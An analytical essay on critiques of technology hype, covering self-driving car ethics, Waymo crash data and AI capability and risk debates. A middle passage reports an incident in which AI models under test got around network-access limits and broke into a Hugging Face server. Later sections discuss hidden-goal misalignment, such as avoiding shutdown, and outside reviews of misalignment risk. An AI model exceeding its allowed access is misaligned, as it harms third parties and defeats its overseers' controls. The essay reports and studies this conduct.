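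Public transport is the obvious alternative. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar*, quotes a finding that drivers die at ten times the rate of transit riders. Waymo, the American company that runs the driverless taxis, replies that society does not have to choose, since private investors pay for its cars. This is a fair point about funding, since the money would probably not have gone to buses otherwise, but taxis and buses also compete for passengers. In *On the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars*, a 2018 interview published by Justice Everywhere, Himmelreich worried that self-driving cars could make public transport more expensive and so deepen inequality.

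### In defence of trolley cases

The best defence of trolley cases is that critics have misunderstood their purpose. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that they are like laboratory experiments, not models of real traffic. A physicist can learn about gravity by dropping a feather in a vacuum, even though feathers normally fall through air. Similarly, a case whose outcomes are known for certain may show whether the number of deaths matters, or whether killing is worse than letting die. The philosopher Patrick Lin, whose defence Roff discusses, thinks trolley cases isolate these two questions. Lawlor adds that anyone who approves of diverting the trolley but thinks a car should not swerve should explain the difference.

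Lawlor has a good answer to the complaint that trolley cases are unrealistic, but it is harder to see how a verdict about deaths that are certain would become a rule about one-in-ten-million risks. Himmelreich quotes the legal scholar Barbara Fried, who concluded that none of the principles from four decades of trolley problems could handle ordinary risk. Our reactions to trolley cases may also be unreliable. In *Of trolleys and self-driving cars*, Königs distinguishes optimistic solutions to the trolley problem, according to which our reactions track morally relevant differences, from pessimistic ones, according to which they don't. If the pessimists are right, engineers should be wary of relying on anyone's reaction to a particular crash.

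Trolley cases still feature heavily in philosophical writing about self-driving cars, but much of the recent work is about whether they are useful. Nyholm (2023) spends a chapter on that question in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*. Another approach is to apply existing rules. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) presents a researcher's view that automated vehicles should follow the same social contract that drivers already do, and that this essentially solves the problem.

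### The cars arrived

Selwyn's complaint about barely existing technologies would have been a fair one to make about self-driving cars when this debate began. In 2015 nobody could hail a driverless taxi. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to other cities. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by June 2026 and now drive more than 4 million miles a week.

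Waymo calculates that its cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the reduction was 95%, which implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. IIHS, a safety research institute that insurers fund, found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. It found a smaller reduction in all crashes that people would normally report to the police, at 68% overall and 35% in San Francisco. IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, and other companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate those companies' crash rates.

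The ethicists who started early on self-driving cars had better grounds than those who worried about mind-reading machines. Himmelreich noted in his interview that in 2017 Waymo's test cars already drove more than 5,500 miles on average before a driver had to intervene or something else went wrong. That was decent evidence that cars would drive themselves, but there was much less evidence that they would have to choose between victims.

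### Closed lanes and police signals

Waymo's crash figures cover only surface streets, because its cars have driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars drove into a freeway construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in California as an "imminent hazard". Waymo also stopped freeway rides elsewhere. It had offered them in five of its operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

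Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May and filed a recall report in June, after its cars entered closed work zones more than a dozen times (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts another 11 closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9. Waymo says none of them involved a collision or an injury. It has since recalled all 4,488 of its cars twice, once for entering closed lanes and once for failing to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand. It fixed the second fault with new software but has no final fix for the first.

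The ban and the recalls concerned cars that failed to recognise closed lanes and to obey officers' signals, not cars that had to choose between victims. The people at risk included construction workers. Philosophers who use trolley cases can't discover this kind of failure, because they assume the car has understood the scene. Himmelreich doesn't mention roadworks among his everyday examples, but anyone who studied ordinary driving for long would come across them. So would a researcher who asked road crews what they feared, since human drivers enter closures too.

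Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examines 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. When a Waymo was at fault, it had almost always been too cautious, for example by stopping on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. The crash reports suggest that trolley cases account for little of the harm so far, though they can't prove that no car ever faced one.

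### Forty thousand deaths a year

Crashes kill about 40,000 people and injure 2.4 million in the United States each year, according to round figures from the business professor Ethan Mollick in eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The official death count for 2023 was 40,901. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. Waymo's cars drive 4 million miles a week, or roughly one mile in every 15,000. At the national average death rate, about three people would have died over the distance Waymo's cars had covered by June, which is too few for a reliable comparison. Waymo does not yet publish a comparison for deaths alone.

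Nearly all of this harm comes from cars driven by people, so a scholar who followed Vinsel's rule would start with speeding, drunk driving and dangerous streets. But the scholar would also have good reason to study driverless taxis. If they can prevent four out of five injury crashes wherever they replace human drivers, few other changes to the roads would prevent as many injuries.

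## Artificial intelligence as a test of the argument

In a 2023 article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Vinsel advised managers not to get distracted by generative AI, software that produces text or images on request. The technology has changed greatly since then, so readers can now compare his article with what happened.

Vinsel starts from the view that people get bad information during a bubble. He borrows the business scholars Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch's idea that bubbles depend on stories about how a technology will change the world, and adds that the early stories usually promise too much. Money spreads these stories further, and he quotes figures showing that funding for generative AI rose from $613 million in 2022 to $2.3 billion in 2023. He told managers to be especially careful with claims from consultancies, vendors and industry analysts, and to ask what anyone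 knows about a product before asking how it might evolve.

The article makes claims about what the software can do, how it will affect businesses and jobs, and what deserves people's attention. A reader can accept one and reject another, and the evidence from 2026 supports some much better than others.

### What the models can do

The stories Vinsel called unrealistic included the claim that ChatGPT was only a few steps from artificial general intelligence, meaning software that thinks at least as well as people do. He pointed out that ChatGPT cited texts that did not exist. He was right about ChatGPT at the time, but later models improved much faster than his warning would have led a manager to expect.

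METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this progress by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finding the length of task that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 that length was about an hour for the best models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

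Models are weaker at tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have made the fastest progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check each answer and provide feedback during training. The 27-hour figure is therefore weak evidence of how models perform on work where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one.

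Some recent forecasts have looked too cautious. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, guessed that the best model would manage software tasks of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) wrote in March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, that this already seemed much too conservative, because a new model had reached about 12 hours, up from five for its predecessor. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's figure for November is close to Cotra's original guess, but the comparison is rough because METR had changed the tasks by then.

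Vinsel writes that business futurists have terrible track records, and he may be right about them. But Cotra was extending a measured trend, and that kind of forecast has been reasonably accurate. Vinsel also quotes Amara's law, which holds that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. His article makes little use of the second half of the law, which is a reason to take long-run forecasts seriously.

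Vinsel's scepticism about AI's capabilities is now out of date. His complaint about bad information has held up better, though secrecy is now as much a problem as exaggeration. In the autumn METR studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its main estimate, as summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help its competitors. That may be a good reason, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check a very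 important result.

### Profits and jobs

Vinsel's economic claims have held up better. He predicted that generative AI would probably follow the pattern of earlier digital technologies, which gave some companies a short-term advantage that disappeared once everybody had them. He also told managers there was no evidence that a company would fall behind if it paused to think before adopting the new tools.

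McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that eight in ten respondents thought AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% said it had contributed to their organisation's operating profit, essentially the same share as a year earlier. McKinsey is a consultancy, so Vinsel would have told managers to be wary of it. But a firm that advises companies on AI has little to gain from reporting limited effects on profit, so this finding is more credible than a spectacular one.

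Slow adoption may explain part of the gap. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports a survey with 1,719 responses from 97 countries. Only 12% of respondents said their organisations were scaling up AI agents in IT, and 3% said so for manufacturing. Agents are programs that carry out multi-step work with little supervision. If few companies use them widely, even a large improvement in the agents' abilities will take time to appear in the accounts.

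On jobs, Vinsel attacked a study by OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania. He relied on an essay by the economist Gary Smith and Jeffrey Funk, Vinsel's co-author on the 2022 review of failed technologies. Smith and Funk had noticed that the study used the same government database as a 2016 study by Oxford University and Deloitte, which found it highly probable that automation would eliminate many jobs by 2030. Seven years of trends did not seem to support the earlier study, so Vinsel saw little reason to trust the later one. This is a reasonable ground for doubt, but his article describes the OpenAI study first as predicting how many jobs AI would affect and then as projecting how many would be lost, even though a job can change a great deal without disappearing.

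Recent evidence favours him. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reports that 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's head count over the next year, but only 14% in 2026 said it had. Even so, 39% now expect a reduction in the coming year. If that forecast is too high by the same proportion, about 17% will see one.

These figures count organisations, not jobs, so a company that cut three posts counts as much as one that cut 3,000. They also miss companies that kept the same number of staff but would have hired more without AI. They don't measure the change in employment across an economy, and the Oxford and Deloitte forecast still has several years to run. But anyone who expected job losses to rise as fast as AI's capabilities has so far been wrong, as Vinsel said they would be.

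### Attention, and the charge against AI ethics centres

Vinsel criticized pessimists as well as enthusiasts. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute argued in an open letter that models more powerful than GPT-4 threatened humanity, and called for a six-month ban on training them. Vinsel grouped the letter with statements by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had said AI would eclipse the agricultural and industrial revolutions combined. He thought both sides were promoting "feverish visions of the future" that did little to help a manager decide what to buy.

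Vinsel told managers to postpone the question "How could this evolve?" That was sound advice for managers, who need to know whether a tool works now. But a legislator may be writing rules that will apply for ten years, and a scholar may need as long to build up expertise, so some people do have to ask it.

The 2023 article doesn't mention the university centres that study the ethics of AI. Whether Vinsel's complaint about scholars is fair to them depends on what they study and who pays for it. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) argues that misleading claims about AI reward some directions of research over others. This supports Vinsel's premise about incentives, but it doesn't show that any particular centre has given in to them.

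To test the charge, someone would have to go through a centre's projects and record who funded each one and whether people were already using the technology when the project began. The start date matters because a project that begins as speculation can later concern a present harm. If a centre had started work in 2021 on AI models that break into other organisations' computers, most people would have called the project speculative. In July 2026, the AI company Hugging Face reported an intrusion into its datasets, and OpenAI then admitted that its own models were responsible.

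A critic who counted the centre's projects in 2021 would have considered them a distraction, but by 2026 they would look like useful preparation. A fair count would therefore also include the share of initially speculative technologies that later came into use, and without that count the charge against AI ethics centres is only a suspicion.

Ignoring the future also has drawbacks. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the political left has largely refused to engage seriously with AI and left the debate to the right. It quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who predicts that the left will come to see this as a generational mistake. OpenAI has an interest in people taking AI seriously, but a movement that wants to influence a technology still needs to know what it can do.

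### Extinction warnings as a sales pitch

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI might well escape human control and cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who still works there, agreed and put the chance of extinction in the next decade at more than 10%. Richard Seymour's response in Jacobin, *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), applies Vinsel's term "criti-hype" to such warnings.

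Seymour argues that a machine powerful enough to destroy everyone also sounds worth an enormous investment. He thinks Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, and that the belief gives them a reason to keep building: if conscientious people don't develop the technology, unscrupulous ones will. *The extinction pitch* (2026), the version of the essay on the website Africa Is a Country, notes that the warnings haven't hurt valuations, and cites internal reports that put Anthropic's at $965 billion. That shows investors have tolerated the warnings, but they may have invested because of revenue or the models' performance.

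Seymour also objects to the theory behind the warnings, which holds that a model might acquire a goal its developers never intended, such as avoiding being switched off, and conceal it until it could act. He replies that a language model has no more inner goals than a thermostat. Researchers may find it convenient to describe its behaviour in terms of goals, but he thinks they are wrong to treat this description as a cause that could produce further goals, such as acquiring money or weapons.

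The distinction is useful, but it doesn't remove the danger. In Seymour's own example, the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI was testing its models on hacking tasks and had relaxed their usual restrictions. By his account, the models inferred that a server at Hugging Face held the solutions, found a way around the limits on their network access, and broke in. He concludes that they did what they were told and "nothing went rogue". Yet somebody had set the limits they got around. Whether the models had a goal in any deeper sense would matter little to the server's owner. The incident is still very far from extinction, and Seymour is right that it showed carelessness at OpenAI.

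Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, extend the charge to protesters. They argue that "AI" doesn't name a single kind of technology, and that people who protest against it as a whole make it sound like one independent agent, which supports the industry's story about how powerful its products are. Their conclusion that policies meant to govern "AI" will necessarily fail is too strong, because a law can have AI in its title and still regulate particular uses, as the European Union's AI Act does by banning emotion detection in schools and workplaces.

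### Whether a profitable warning can be true

A company can profit from a true warning. Firms that sell flood defences do well when people worry about floods, but we still have to look at the river to find out whether a town will flood. Seymour's account of who benefits from the warnings therefore can't show that they are false.

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) adds evidence that the warnings did not start as marketing. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was discussing the danger in 2013, years before the company existed. Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares by leaving. Alexander also lists Geoffrey Hinton among the unaffiliated experts,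 but Hinton worked at Google until 2023 and is better described as having left the industry.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the companies invented the threat, but much of it doesn't answer Seymour, who already accepts that the warnings are sincere. A survey also doesn't show how likely extinction is. The respondents know a lot about AI, but nobody has a record of past cases to calculate the odds from, and researchers hear the same stories about the future as everyone else.

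Writers also disagree about whom the warnings help. The journalist Brian Merchant has accused the industry of "doom marketing" and does not believe AI will exterminate anyone. But in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, Merchant (2026) suggests that fear of extinction may strengthen public opposition to the big technology companies. He thinks Coxon's warning attracted attention partly because people already knew about AI's other harms and the physical impact of data centres. If so, concern about extinction can grow alongside concern about present harm. A week before it published Seymour's essay, Jacobin published *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), in which Garrison Lovely treats existential risks from AI as real and concludes that managing them means taking on the industry's concentrated power.

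### An outside assessment

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low. One section covered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

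The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Even so, the review doesn't fit the description of criti-hype, because it concludes that the models were too weak to be very dangerous.

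AI could cause a catastrophe through misalignment only if models were capable of it and behaved in ways their developers couldn't control. The evidence concerns the first condition. METR's measurements show capability rising quickly, so the main reason for calling the risk low may not last. METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

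Much less is known about how more powerful models would behave. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent" and says there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report results from alignment tests, but training may just have taught the models to do well on them.

Nordmann's demand for evidence is therefore only partly met. Like a climate forecast, the warning rests on a measured trend, but nobody has an equally good way to predict what the models would do with greater abilities. Hubinger's 10% is a judgement, and Roache's case for preparing for unlikely disasters is hard to apply when the probability is so uncertain. Research on the question is still not a distraction, because better methods for testing today's models would show whether the warnings are justified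 and help prevent incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

### If the hype came true

Vinsel and most other critics of hype object that it is inaccurate or unsupported. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), for example, quotes a definition of hype as the "misrepresentation and overinflation" of what AI can do. Chowdhary, Zhang and Green (2026), in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, think this objection misses the main problem. They argue that hype matters because it builds power. It helps the industry concentrate money and influence, spreads AI quickly through many parts of the economy, and leaves the public with little say over where the technology goes. They call this "entrenchment".

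Suppose a company promises that its software will do most office work, and raises enough money on that promise to buy its rivals and win long government contracts. If the software then works as promised, a critic who objected only to exaggeration has no objection left. Chowdhary and colleagues would still object, perhaps more strongly, because software that works is harder to get rid of.

Only parts of Vinsel's argument depend on claims about technology being inaccurate. One is his premise that forecasts are often wrong. Another is the charge of criti-hype, since a critic who repeats a well-supported claim does not add to hype. But a claim can go beyond the evidence available at the time and still come true later. Vinsel could therefore say that the enthusiasts of 2023 lacked good grounds for their confidence, even where later models proved them right. This would defend his criticism of their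 reasoning, but not an expectation that they would be wrong.

His other premises would hold even if every forecast were accurate. Grants and book contracts could still draw scholars towards fashionable subjects, research time would still be scarce, and people would still lack decent housing and clean water. The rule that scholars should start from suffering doesn't depend on AI falling short of the forecasts either, though it would lead some of them to study AI once AI was causing enough of the suffering.

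The practical advice also differs. Vinsel recommended "organized skepticism", which means testing claims rigorously instead of dismissing them. Chowdhary and colleagues argue that hype should be met with "contestation" rather than better understanding of the technology. By this they mean undermining the legitimacy of the people who spread hype and building collective power to pursue other plans for AI. Yet campaigners need to know whether a product works, because the case against a useless product differs from the case against an effective one that gives its owner too much control. The groups that opposed emotion detection in Europe used both approaches.
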